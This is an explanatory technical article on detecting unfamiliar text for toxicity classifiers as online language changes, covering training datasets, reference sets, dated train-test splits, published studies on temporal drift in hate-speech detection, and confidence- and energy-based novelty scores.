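# Out-of-distribution detection for toxicity classifiers as online language changes

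## What counts as unfamiliar text for a toxicity classifier

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely readers are to find a comment abusive, hateful or threatening. Newspapers, forums and researchers use these models because people post far more than moderators can read. The models learn from comments that people labelled in the past, but online language changes as new insults appear and platforms gain users who write in ways the labelled comments never contained. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to detect such text automatically, before anyone acts on the score. A tutorial from RBC Borealis, the research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada, gives the example of a model trained to sort English restaurant reviews, which nobody should apply to a review in Hungarian. The difference is rarely so clear with toxic comments, because an unfamiliar comment is usually in the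 right language and may differ from familiar ones by a single word.

### From labelled comments to a score

Building a toxicity classifier starts with collecting comments and having people label them. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) did this in *Ex Machina* with comments from English Wikipedia's discussion pages. At least ten crowd workers judged whether each of 115,737 comments contained a personal attack. Only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 comments did, so the team added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, and 16.9% of those contained attacks. The workers often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

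That disagreement affects what a score means. Suppose seven of ten workers call a comment an attack. If the builder records only the majority label, the model's score estimates the chance that most workers would call a comment an attack, but if the builder records 0.7, it estimates the share of workers who would.

Toxicity classifiers are now usually trained by fine-tuning. The builder takes a language model that has already learned general patterns from a large body of text, adds a small output layer, and continues training on the labelled comments. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google. The output layer produces a number z, which the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts to a score between 0 and 1, so z = 2 becomes 0.88. A platform then picks a cut-off,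 such as 0.7, and hides or reviews comments that score above it.

Two public collections, both with Jigsaw (a Google subsidiary) behind them, supply much of the training data:

- Wikipedia comments: discussion-page comments from 2004 to 2015. The version that Kivlichan and colleagues use has 223,549 of them, 9.6% toxic.
- Civil Comments: reader comments from about 50 English-language news sites, 2015 to 2017. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, count 1,804,875 of them, 8% toxic.

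Kivlichan and colleagues put the toxic share of Civil Comments at 2.5%, counting a somewhat larger set of comments. The share also depends on the cut-off, because the dataset records toxicity as the proportion of raters, usually up to ten per comment, who judged a comment toxic (*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, 2023). The newest of these comments is about nine years old, and researchers should measure how much their age reduces a classifier's accuracy.

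Jigsaw will keep its own classifier, Perspective API, active until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but will take no new usage requests after February 2026 and offer no direct help with migration. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes a free service that handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and was used in the comment systems of the New York Times and Vox Media. According to the paper, Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers and normalised its scores against an artificial set that was half toxic and half harmless, so the scores were never calibrated to real-world text.

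No single successor has replaced Perspective API. Hartmann and colleagues go through the candidates. Detoxify is an open model trained on Jigsaw's competition data. OpenAI's moderation endpoint has thirteen fixed categories, and OpenAI may change the underlying model without changing its name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open-weight models to which the user supplies a written policy defining harm. There is little evidence of what platforms have switched to. In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the forum software Discourse, one reply says that the company's customers use "Triage by Persona", a feature of its AI plugin that each community can adapt.

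### Turning familiarity into a number

A detector compares each comment with a reference set, the collection of texts it treats as familiar. A comment is in-distribution if it comes from the same source of data as the reference set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) defines the task formally for the case where the reference set is the training data. The training pairs of text x and label y come from a distribution p(x, y), and the detector must determine whether a new text x′ also comes from it. If the reference set is Civil Comments, another reader comment from the same news sites in 2016 is in-distribution, and a message from a game chat in 2026 is OOD.

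Nobody can observe p directly, so a detector computes a novelty score, a number that rises as a text looks less like the reference set. A crude score is the share of a comment's words that don't appear in the reference set. "What a complete idiot" scores 0 against any large set of news comments, but "What a complete grelbin" scores 0.25 because one of its four words is an invented insult.

Serious detectors mostly use embeddings instead of word lists. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text, with similar texts placed close together. If each text had only two numbers, "you are an idiot" might be at (0.9, 0.1), "what a fool you are" at (0.8, 0.2) and "lovely recipe, thanks" at (0.1, 0.9). The two insults are 0.14 apart, and the first is 1.13 from the recipe comment. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but distance is calculated the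 same way.

AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a novelty score separates unfamiliar (OOD) text from familiar text. AUROC is the chance that a random OOD text scores higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. If three OOD comments score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.15, and three familiar ones score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the OOD comment scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. AUROC needs no threshold, but FPR95 does. FPR95 is the share of familiar texts wrongly flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the OOD texts. With only three OOD comments, that means catching all of them, so the threshold drops to 0.15. Two of the three familiar comments score above it, so FPR95 is 67%.

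Some papers use the same name for the reverse measure. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, set the threshold so that 95% of familiar texts pass, and report the share of OOD texts that also pass. That share is 33% for the six comments above. The same detector can get a different figure under each definition, so two published figures are comparable only if they use the same one.

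### What can change about the text

Arora and colleagues classify OOD text by which features have shifted. They divide a text's representation into semantic features, which correlate with the label, and background features, which are independent of it. In their example of sentiment in film and book reviews, semantic features such as the word "best" indicate sentiment in both, while background features change, with "movie" replaced by "book".

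A background shift is a change in style, source or vocabulary that leaves the classes themselves unchanged. A classifier trained on Wikipedia discussions will have seen many comments like "your edits are rubbish", but on a gaming server the same rudeness looks like "ur aim is rubbish lol". Kivlichan and colleagues build a benchmark on such a shift, training models on Wikipedia comments and then deploying them on Civil Comments.

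A semantic shift occurs when new content belongs to a class or kind that was absent from training. If the labelled data contain insults and threats but no calls to gang up on someone, then "everyone go and leave her bakery one star" is a new kind of abuse, even though each word in it is ordinary.

Concept drift occurs when the correct toxicity label for the same words changes over time. "You should go and touch grass" was once advice about gardens or fresh air, but it is now a put-down for someone who spends too long online. The first two kinds of shift change p(x), the mix of texts that arrive, whereas concept drift changes p(y | x), the right label for a given text. A novelty score computed from the text alone cannot detect concept drift if the phrase was already in the reference set.

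Arora and colleagues call their split between background and semantic features a simplification, and the line is less clear for toxicity than for film reviews. Borkan and colleagues note that classifiers have wrongly associated the names of often-attacked groups with toxicity, and Hartmann and colleagues recall that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's early tests. The word "gay" does not make a comment abusive, but it raised the model's toxicity score. If such a classifier is moved to a forum where gay users talk about their own lives, the classes stay the same, so this is a background shift by definition, but the scores immediately become wrong.

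### Unfamiliar, toxic, or misclassified

Whether a text is unfamiliar, whether it is toxic, and whether the classifier is wrong about it are separate questions, though people who discuss this problem often conflate them. The table gives a toxic and a harmless comment for each combination of familiar or unfamiliar text and right or wrong classification. The comments and scores are invented, the reference set is a collection of old news comments, and the cut-off is 0.5.

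| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar text** | Toxic: "You are an idiot" (0.95). Harmless: "Thanks for the link" (0.02) | Toxic: "Well done, genius, you broke it again" (0.08). Harmless: "You killed it last night, congratulations" (0.80) |
| **Unfamiliar text** | Toxic: "ur loadout is garbage, uninstall" (0.85). Harmless: "My levain doubled by noon" (0.03) | Toxic: "What a complete grelbin" (0.10). Harmless: "That bassline is filthy, I'm dead" (0.75) |

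The case in the lower left cell does occur in practice. Arora and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on short film reviews and tested it on Yelp reviews of businesses. A novelty score separated the two sources almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.987, yet the classifier was right on 94.4% of the Yelp reviews and 93.8% of the film reviews. Sending every Yelp review to a person would have wasted that person's time. In the same experiments, a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another fell from 90.1% to 67.5% accuracy on a new source, where the novelty score reached an AUROC of 0.946. The new text was about equally easy to detect in both cases, but only the second model lost accuracy. Neither task is toxicity detection, and the models date from before 2021, but the distinction between novelty and error does not depend on the task or the model.

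Familiar text can be toxic too. *TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) plots the embeddings of tweets, and an offensive tweet that calls everyone in the #MeToo movement racist lies in the middle of the ordinary ones.

Some errors on familiar text are hard to define because readers disagree about the correct label. Kivlichan and colleagues separate data uncertainty, which comes from raters who understand the same comment differently, from model uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the training data, such as new words and misspellings. More training data reduces only model uncertainty, which is also what OOD detection is meant to catch. A comment that half of all readers find abusive may be as familiar as any other, in which case a high novelty score would be misleading.

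Published definitions sometimes combine all three questions. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) uses "OOD toxicity" for toxic content that a model still cannot identify after training. Under this definition, the sarcastic "well done, genius" is OOD when the model misses it, even though nothing in it is new, and a new insult is not OOD if the model catches it. The definition may suit the paper's goal of making language models less toxic, but it is no use for building an OOD detector, because applying it requires already knowing which comments the classifier got wrong.

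### Choosing the reference set

Whether "idiot" counts as unfamiliar depends on what is in the reference set, and builders fill it in two quite different ways.

One option is to define familiar text as the classifier's own training data, including toxic comments. An alarm then means that the score should not be trusted, and doesn't indicate whether the comment is toxic. Abbas and colleagues take this approach, fine-tuning Llama 2, an open-weight language model from Meta, to label text as non-toxic, toxic, or out-of-distribution (OOD). Their non-toxic examples are Civil Comments with a toxicity score of 0, their toxic examples are those with a score above 0.6, and their OOD examples are artificial text written by a larger model. They test the model on material that includes school maths problems, which they call far-OOD because the whole domain is different, and ToxiGen, a set of machine-written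 toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, which they call near-OOD. The correct label for a hateful ToxiGen statement is therefore "OOD", and another system or person has to identify it as hateful.

This choice requires the builder to have the training data and know when it changes. If the classifier is retrained without notice, as happens at Perspective, the detector is still based on the old model. The builder also needs somewhere to send the comments the classifier abstains on. The detector doesn't flag familiar abuse, so the classifier has to be good at catching it.

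The other way is to fill the reference set with acceptable text only. The detector then does the classifier's job, because any text it flags as unfamiliar is treated as probably harmful. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, use about 40,000 harmless chatbot requests as their reference set and no toxic examples. They argue that a list of known harms is always out of date, that acceptable use is compact enough to describe, and that an attack has to depart from normal language to work. The last claim is plausible for a string of odd symbols meant to trick a chatbot, but much less plausible for insults, which people often write in normal language. They report very good separation on toxicity benchmarks, but several of those benchmarks consist of tweets while the safe text consists of chatbot requests, so the difference in source could account for part of the result.

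Under the acceptable-only scheme, a builder has to collect every acceptable manner of writing on the platform and keep adding to the collection. The detector flags whatever is missing, whether a dialect, a hobby's jargon or last month's slang, as suspected abuse, and the people who write that way bear the consequences. Ganguly and colleagues accept this openly and include off-topic queries in their definition of the harmful side. Abbas and colleagues want to detect an off-topic query such as a maths problem so that the system can skip the harm filter, whereas the acceptable-only scheme would treat it as a threat.

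The reference set also has to be free of toxic comments. At the 0.9% rate that Wulczyn and colleagues found, 40,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia comments would contain about 360 personal attacks, and each would make similar attacks look normal. Even if every attack were removed, the word "idiot" would remain in the set through harmless comments such as "I felt like such an idiot".

Cao and colleagues instead give their detectors a single unlabelled mixture in which about 3% of the texts are offensive or hateful, a set-up that RBC Borealis calls outlier detection. A detector used this way flags only comments that are unusual within the batch, so it can miss abuse during a pile-on, when abuse is common.

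## Measuring how far the language has moved since training

Builders use a dated split to measure how much accuracy a toxicity classifier loses as its training data age. They train the classifier on comments from one period and test it on comments from later periods. Most published accuracy figures come from random splits, where the training and test comments cover the same period. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review from a field with the same problem, points out that the two kinds of split measure different things, and that only the dated split is relevant to how a system will perform once it is in use.

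### Splitting labelled comments by date

The procedure has four steps.

1. Sort the labelled comments by posting date and cut them into consecutive periods, such as years, with the same number of comments in each.
2. Train a classifier on the earliest period alone, keeping back a fifth of it for choosing settings.
3. Test that classifier on every later period.
4. Train a new classifier on the next period, test it on everything after that, and continue until only the last period is left.

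These steps follow *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (Agarwal and Nenkova, 2021). Agarwal and Nenkova keep the periods equal in size because more training data usually means higher accuracy, so a training set that grew every year would mix the effect of size with the effect of date. They choose settings on data from the training period because future comments aren't available at training time. They found that choosing settings on data from the test year could exaggerate the benefit of newer training data.

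On *ParsHate* (2026), a benchmark of Persian hate speech from 2013 to 2022, models trained and tested on a single year scored lower overall than a model trained on a mixture of all the years, even though their training data matched the test period. The paper attributes this to the small amount of data for each year. The mixed model's scores also varied less from year to year, but it had trained on text from every year in the test, so this doesn't show how well it would perform on text from 2023.

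A test set from the training period is a useful control because it gives a baseline for measuring any drop in performance on later text. In *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) trained a model on news articles from August 2004 to December 2006, then tested it on other articles from those months, articles from 2007, and articles from early 2008.

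The builder also has to compute everything, including the vocabulary and any word weights, from the training period alone, so that information about later comments doesn't leak into training. The data must also cover enough time, because change can't be measured by splitting a single snapshot. The two Jigsaw collections cover different periods, with the Wikipedia comments ending in 2015 and Civil Comments beginning that year, but they also come from different sites. When a model is trained on one and tested on the other, as in the benchmark by Kivlichan and colleagues, its score reflects both the new period and the new site, and there is no way to separate their effects.

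### Why one future test set is not enough

Many studies fix one late test year and compare models trained on different earlier years. Agarwal and Nenkova object that this never measures the same model twice, so it cannot show whether any model got worse. Their own results for RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, illustrate the problem on the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in tweets. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's finds that are correct) and recall (the share of the real names that it finds), on a scale from 0 to 100.

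| Test year | Trained on 2014 | Trained on 2015 | Trained on 2016 | Trained on 2017 | Trained on 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 67.5 | | | | |
| 2016 | 69.4 | 72.0 | | | |
| 2017 | 68.3 | 70.5 | 70.3 | | |
| 2018 | 67.8 | 68.3 | 69.3 | 68.6 | |
| 2019 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 78.9 | 78.3 | 80.0 |

Each column gives one model's scores over time, and each row compares models of different ages on the same tweets. The 2014 model scored ten points higher in 2019 than in 2015, so the bottom row, where it scores 2.2 points below the 2018 model, is not evidence that it decayed. The 2019 tweets were easier for every model. Tweets also changed in these years for a reason unrelated to vocabulary. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, and the tweets of 2018 were longer and named more people and places.

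Agarwal and Nenkova summarize the columns with a deterioration score. This is the average of M(i, j) − M(i, i+1) over all models and all test periods after their first, where M(i, j) is the score of a model trained on period i and tested on period j. A negative value means that models got worse with time. The ten differences in the table average +3.2. Without the 2019 row, the remaining six average −0.5, so whether the models seem to improve or decline depends on a single unusual year. A matching adaptation score, +1.4 here, averages the gain on the same test data from replacing the oldest model with a newer one.

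The two scores can differ. Newer training data helped on all four tasks in the study, but the models did not always deteriorate. RoBERTa got better over time at judging whether product reviews were positive, but worse at sorting New York Times articles by section. A model trained on articles from 1987 to 1989 scored 84.2 on articles from the next three years and 78.2 on those from 2002 to 2004. Models without pre-training, which learned words only from their labelled data, deteriorated significantly on three of the four tasks. The labels in all four tasks stay correct over time; for example, a person's name in a 2014 tweet is still a name. Toxicity labels can change, so a toxicity classifier may lose accuracy in a way that these experiments exclude by design.

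### Twenty models on six years of Reddit posts

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on hate speech year by year. Eleven were open models that follow written instructions (FLAN-T5, FLAN-Alpaca and mT0, in several sizes), and four were versions of RoBERTa fine-tuned to detect hate speech. The rest were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and Moderation API, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek LLM, and Perspective API. All date from 2024 or earlier. The team gave the models no labelled examples and told them to classify each text as "respectful" or "toxic". The texts were 3,000 English Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, taken from a dataset of online attacks in Singapore.

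The study's main measure is time-sensitive macro F1. F1_t is the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and non-hateful labels in year t, and the overall score is the average of F1_t over all T years, (1/T) Σ F1_t. GPT-4o did best with 0.708, and Perspective API came fifth with 0.635. A model that falls from 0.8 to 0.6 can have the same average as one that stays at 0.7, so the yearly figures matter more than the ranking.

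For most models, F1 on hateful posts fell between 2017 and 2022 while F1 on non-hateful posts rose. For example, mT0-large's F1 fell from 0.505 to 0.381 on hateful posts and rose from 0.546 to 0.629 on non-hateful posts. Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely on older associations of words and miss newer ones, such as the use of "gammon", a word for ham, as a political insult.

Hateful posts also became rarer in the sample, which could explain much of this pattern because F1 depends on how common they are. The scores of FLAN-T5-small, one of the weakest models, show how much rarer. Its F1 on hateful posts is 0 in every year, as expected from a model that labels every post non-hateful. Such a model has perfect recall on non-hateful posts, and its precision equals their share of the sample, s, so its F1 on them is 2s/(1 + s). The published values of 0.671 for 2017 and 0.828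 for 2022 give s = 0.50 and s = 0.71, so the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% to about 29%.

When a smaller share of posts is hateful, a model with unchanged error rates produces more false alarms for each hateful post it catches, so its F1 on hateful posts falls. Given that share, the two F1 scores for a year determine how many hateful posts the model caught and how many harmless ones it wrongly flagged. The last two columns below are calculated this way.

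| Model | F1 on hateful posts, 2017 → 2022 | F1 on non-hateful posts, 2017 → 2022 | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mT0-large | 0.505 → 0.381 | 0.546 → 0.629 | 49% → 49% | 44% → 44% |
| Perspective API | 0.494 → 0.443 | 0.723 → 0.837 | 35% → 34% | 8% → 8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.762 → 0.603 | 0.737 → 0.742 | 81% → 81% | 31% → 36% |
| FLAN-T5-xl | 0.748 → 0.557 | 0.760 → 0.763 | 74% → 66% | 23% → 30% |

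By this measure, mT0-large and Perspective API were about as good in 2022 as in 2017. GPT-4o caught the same proportion of hateful posts but wrongly flagged more harmless ones, and only FLAN-T5-xl got worse in both respects. There were only about 500 posts a year on average, so differences of a few percentage points could be due to chance. Anyone who repeats the test should report both error rates for each year or use the same proportion of hateful posts in every year.

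The yearly scores also don't measure how a model ages after training. The training cutoffs given in the paper are all September 2021 or later, and GPT-4o's is October 2023, which is after every post in the test. The scores show whether some years' posts are harder for a given model. Measuring ageing would require training a model only on text up to 2017 and testing it on posts from later years.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also compared their model ranking with those from four ordinary, undated benchmarks. The correlations with the yearly Reddit test ranged from −0.15 to −0.28, so models that did well on the ordinary benchmarks tended, if anything, to do worse on the Reddit posts. One fine-tuned RoBERTa model scored 0.949 on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences, but only 0.592 on the Reddit posts. With 20 models, all the 90% confidence intervals include zero, so the negative correlations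 may be due to chance. Even so, a builder can't use a high score on an undated benchmark to predict how a model will do on dated posts.

### Swapping in new words

A second experiment in *Hatevolution* tests the effect of new vocabulary alone. It uses 341 pairs of Reddit sentences that are identical except that one contains a word that entered English between 2020 and 2023 and the other contains an older expression with the same meaning. Three annotators labelled the sentences hateful or not, with substantial agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.67). Because both sentences in a pair mean the same thing, a model should give them the same label. The label-flip rate is the share of pairs for which it gives different labels.

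Six of the 20 models changed their label on more than 10% of pairs: FLAN-T5-large (16.0%), GPT-3.5-turbo (14.9%), FLAN-Alpaca-xl, mT0-large, FLAN-T5-xl and FLAN-T5-base. GPT-4o did so on 9.4%. The specialised classifiers changed labels less often. The rate was between 3.5% and 6.5% for the four RoBERTa models and 2.9% for Perspective API, which also had the highest macro F1 (0.707). A low rate doesn't by itself show that a classifier works well. OpenAI's Moderation API had a rate of zero because it gave every sentence the same label.

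The team sorted the new words into three kinds. Lexical ones name something new, such as "long covid". Morphological ones build on existing words, such as "doomscrolling", and semantic ones are existing words with a new meaning, such as "ice" for petrol and diesel vehicles. The average flip rates were 6.4%, 6.5% and 5.3% respectively, too close to say that one kind is harder than another.

The experiment has no control in which one old word replaces another. Any small edit can sometimes change a model's answer, so part of a 15% flip rate may have nothing to do with the word being new. Most of the words also aren't insults, so the result shows that an ordinary new word can change a model's decision about a sentence, but not how often models miss a newly invented slur.

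### A German newspaper before and during the pandemic

*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) is closer to the situation of a platform that trains a classifier and leaves it running. It uses 256,173 reader comments from one of Germany's largest newspapers, dating from November 2018 to June 2020, including the 16,850 that moderators rejected before publication. The labels are therefore the newspaper's own decisions, whereas most public datasets use labels from crowd workers.

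Two classifiers were tested on comments from November 2019 to June 2020. One had trained only on earlier comments and reached an F1 of 0.590. The control had trained on the same number of comments, drawn from all 20 months of data, and reached 0.632. About a third of its training comments came from the test period, but none were in the test set. A random split would have led the newspaper to expect the control's score.

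| Test month | Control, F1 | Dated classifier, F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.693 | 0.655 | 0.038 |
| January 2020 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.010 |
| March 2020 | 0.642 | 0.525 | 0.117 |
| June 2020 | 0.572 | 0.473 | 0.099 |

The difference between the dated classifier and the control almost disappeared in January, then jumped in March when the COVID-19 pandemic took over the news. The control's F1 also fell between November and June, from 0.693 to 0.572, a loss of 0.121 compared with 0.182 for the dated classifier. Justen and colleagues think this may be because most of the control's training comments were old too. A changing proportion of rejected comments could also have contributed, since the team balanced accepted and rejected comments across the whole dataset rather than within each month. The dated classifier's recall fell much less than its F1, from 0.661 to 0.605.

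In a second test they cut the data into five four-month blocks, reduced each to 5,007 comments, trained a classifier on each block and tested it on all the others. F1 dropped by as much as 0.31 when the test block came after the training block, but little or not at all when it came before. They suggest that news coverage builds on earlier stories and keeps their vocabulary, so training data from 2020 includes the words of 2019, while data from 2019 lacks the new words of 2020. They also ranked the words in each block by importance. The rankings were less similar for blocks further apart in time, and the ranking for March to June 2020 differed most from the rest.

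Their classifiers used the 3,000 most frequent words and two-word phrases, without any pre-training. The results of Agarwal and Nenkova suggest that a modern language model would have lost less, but pre-training doesn't remove the problem. Justen and colleagues report an Italian study by Florio and colleagues (2020), who trained on tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested month by month from September 2018 to February 2019. Over those six months, a version of BERT lost 0.227 in F1, against 0.284 for a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. The dataset was about immigrants, a topic that changes quickly with the news. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) notes that the early studies each covered a single dataset or language, so the loss may not be as large for other subjects.

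The German study also lists the words that first appeared in the test period. In March and April 2020, "corona" occurs 3,019 times, "maskenpflicht" (compulsory masks) 229 times and "hamsterkauf" (panic buying) 149 times. New words from earlier months include Kemmerich, a politician's surname, and Hanau, a town. Some entries are probably other readers' usernames. Only a few, such as "nazisau" (Nazi sow), are insults. A detector that flagged unfamiliar words would have flagged thousands of comments about masks and shopping, most of them harmless, along with the few that contained a new insult.

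### Words that acquire a hateful sense

Some new insults are old words that have gained a new meaning. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, listed 19 English words that have both a neutral and a derogatory sense, including "snowflake", "ratchet", "shill" and "karen". They used about 50 million American newspaper articles from 1770 to 1964 to represent the neutral past, and some 50 million online posts from 2001 to 2024, most of them from extremist forums, to represent the present. "Snowflake" occurs 10,836 times in the newspapers, where it usually means a flake of snow, and 1,923 times in the posts, where it can also mean someone who takes offence too easily. "Shill" rose from 338 occurrences to 1,115. The counts don't separate the senses, and those for "karen" include its use as a name.

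Researchers have described three ways a word becomes an insult. People apply the name of a thing, plant or animal to a person, as with "snowflake" and "swine". They turn a personal name or an occupation into a stereotype, as with "karen" and "shill". Or they narrow a descriptive term until it stigmatises a group, as with "retarded", which once meant only "delayed".

All 19 words gained a hateful sense and none lost one. Franzese and colleagues attribute this to their sources, because newspaper editors kept insults out of print and the modern posts come largely from places where insults are common. People were calling each other swine long before 1770, but a newspaper archive would rarely show it. Words also become less hateful when groups reclaim slurs that others used against them. A classifier that learned the old usage will then flag people who are talking about themselves. *HALTT* mentions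 reclamation but doesn't measure it.

The selection of words is also less reliable than the counts. The team narrowed 21,263 entries from existing word lists to 522, then had two of Google's Gemini 3 models judge those words once as an early-twentieth-century linguist and once as a modern one. Repeated runs of the same model shared only about 20% of their selected words, and runs of the two different models shared about 5%. The team therefore pooled ten runs for each model, kept the 23 words that appeared in both pools, and removed four by hand. The instructions for the historical role gave "snowflake" and "retarded" as examples of inoffensive words, so the method did not find those two independently. The list provides examples of words that changed in this way, but it can't show how often such changes happen.

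In all these cases the old meaning stays in use, which makes the change hard to detect. "A snowflake landed on my sleeve" and "typical snowflake, crying again" both consist of words that any large reference set contains, so a score based on the share of unknown words is 0 for both. Their embeddings differ, but the second may well lie close to that of "typical crybaby, moaning again", which the reference set probably also contains. In that case, the comment doesn't count as unfamiliar by its embedding either.

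### Where the changes come from

Accuracy on a dated split can fall for several reasons, and a novelty score responds to only some of them. The table applies to a detector that takes the text of a single comment as input and has a reference set from before the change.

| Source of change | Example | Can the detector notice it? |
|---|---|---|
| New words | "covidiot", which Zhao and colleagues mention | Yes, until the word enters the reference set |
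| Old words with new senses | "snowflake" for a person | Sometimes, if the rest of the sentence is unusual too |
| New targets and events | The pandemic; a politician suddenly in the news | Yes, but harmless comments on the subject score just as high |
| Changed moderation rules | A newspaper becomes more reluctant to reject comments | No |
| Users adapting to enforcement | An everyday word as code for a slur; disguised spelling | Odd spellings often, everyday words rarely |

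Franzese and colleagues describe users who evade filters by giving everyday words a hateful meaning, so enforcement is one reason old words acquire new senses. This differs from ordinary language change because the users are trying to look normal. If a platform blocks one code word, they can pick another, and they have a reason to choose one that is common in harmless comments.

Justen and colleagues divide these causes by which probability changes. They call a change in p(x), the mix of comments that arrive, virtual concept drift, and expect it to be the more common kind in comment moderation. It includes new words and new targets, and also a change in the proportion of abusive comments, which no detector can detect from a single comment. They use "real concept drift" for concept drift in the strict sense, a change in p(y | x). Their examples are new hate speech regulations and a managerial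 decision to raise the threshold for restricting comments. Such a decision makes some of the classifier's answers wrong without immediately changing what readers write, so novelty scores don't change and a drift alarm that monitors only incoming text misses the change too.

An F1 score from a dated split doesn't separate changes in language from changes in moderation either. If the German newspaper had loosened its rules in March 2020, the dated classifier would have lost accuracy that month for a reason unrelated to the pandemic's vocabulary. A builder can check for this by asking current moderators to judge a sample of old comments without seeing the original decisions. Because the comments are the same, any systematic difference between the old and new decisions must come from the rules or the people who apply them.

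People change their minds about comments even when the rules stay the same. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) cites research in which judgements of abusive language shifted between labelling sessions and depended on working conditions. Its own experiment on 24,783 tweets simulates moderators whose accuracy changes over ten time steps, so it does not estimate how large the shift is in practice. A builder can measure the shift by having the same moderators judge some comments twice, a few weeks apart and under the same rules. If they reverse 8% of their own decisions, a 10% difference between old and new labels is weak evidence that the standard has changed.

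## Novelty scores from the classifier's own confidence

The simplest novelty score uses the toxicity classifier's own confidence. If confidence in a comment's label is low, the builder treats the comment as unfamiliar. This requires no second model or stored reference set, and it works with any classifier that returns a probability. However, it assumes that confidence is lower on unfamiliar text, which is often false.

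### Softmax confidence and energy

Take a classifier with two outputs, one for "toxic" and one for "harmless". For a comment x, each output produces a number called a logit. The softmax function converts the two logits, f₁ and f₂, to probabilities that add up to 1:

p(y | x) = e^(f_y) / (e^(f₁) + e^(f₂))

The larger of the two probabilities is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP, and the novelty score is 1 − MSP.

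Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a different summary of the same logits, which they call the energy:

E(x) = −log(e^(f₁) + e^(f₂))

Familiar text should have low energy and unfamiliar text high energy, so energy can be used directly as a novelty score. With more than two classes, the sum in each formula has more terms.

Suppose one comment gets the logits (4, 0) and another gets (14, 10). Both have an MSP of 54.6/(54.6 + 1), or 0.982, because softmax depends only on the gap between the logits, which is 4 in both cases. Their energies are about −4.0 and −14.0, so by energy the first comment is much less familiar than the second.

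Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in a real image classifier trained on small photographs of objects and animals. Its confidence was 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, which it had no class for. The energies for the same two images were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, scoring by energy instead of confidence reduced the share wrongly accepted as familiar from 51% to 33%. The threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar images, which is the reverse definition of FPR95. AUROC rose only slightly, from 0.909 to 0.919.

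The theoretical case for energy is weaker than these figures suggest. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar examples, so that energy reflects how probable an input is. But the usual training loss, −log p(y | x), also depends only on the gap between the logits. A model that gave every toxic training comment the logits (4, 0) would have the same loss on those comments as one that gave them all (14, 10), although the energies would differ. The loss itself doesn't force familiar comments towards low energy, so a builder has to check by experiment whether they end up there.

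Experiments on text have had mixed results. *Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) reports that energy separated familiar from unfamiliar requests better than softmax did in a classifier that sorts requests by what the user wants. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues ran a wider comparison in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (2023), using two pre-trained language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They also tested versions of three of their datasets (patents, Amazon reviews and film genres) reduced to two classes each. With all the classes, energy had a higher AUROC than MSP in all six runs, by between 0.03 and 0.16. With two classes, it had a higher AUROC in only two of the six. Most toxicity classifiers have two classes, so switching from MSP to energy probably won't improve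 them much.

### What a single output leaves out

Many toxicity classifiers produce a single logit, z, and convert it to a toxicity score p with the sigmoid function. This is equivalent to softmax with the logits (z, 0), so (4, 0) and (14, 10) both become z = 4, and the difference in energy between them is lost.

Energy computed from the logits (z, 0) is −log(1 + e^z), which equals log(1 − p), where p is the toxicity score. It therefore only ranks comments by toxicity score, with the least toxic counted as the least familiar. A comment with a toxicity score of 0.95 has an energy of −3.0, and one with a score of 0.02 has an energy of −0.02, so "Thanks for the link" would count as less familiar than "You are an idiot".

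The builder can still measure how close p is to 0.5. Kivlichan and colleagues use p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.018 when p is 0.982. For a single model, this puts comments in the same order as 1 − MSP, and so does entropy, another common measure of uncertainty. Temperature scaling, the usual calibration method, divides every z by the same number so that the scores better match observed error rates, which doesn't change the order of |z|. AUROC depends only on the order, so all of these scores have the same AUROC.

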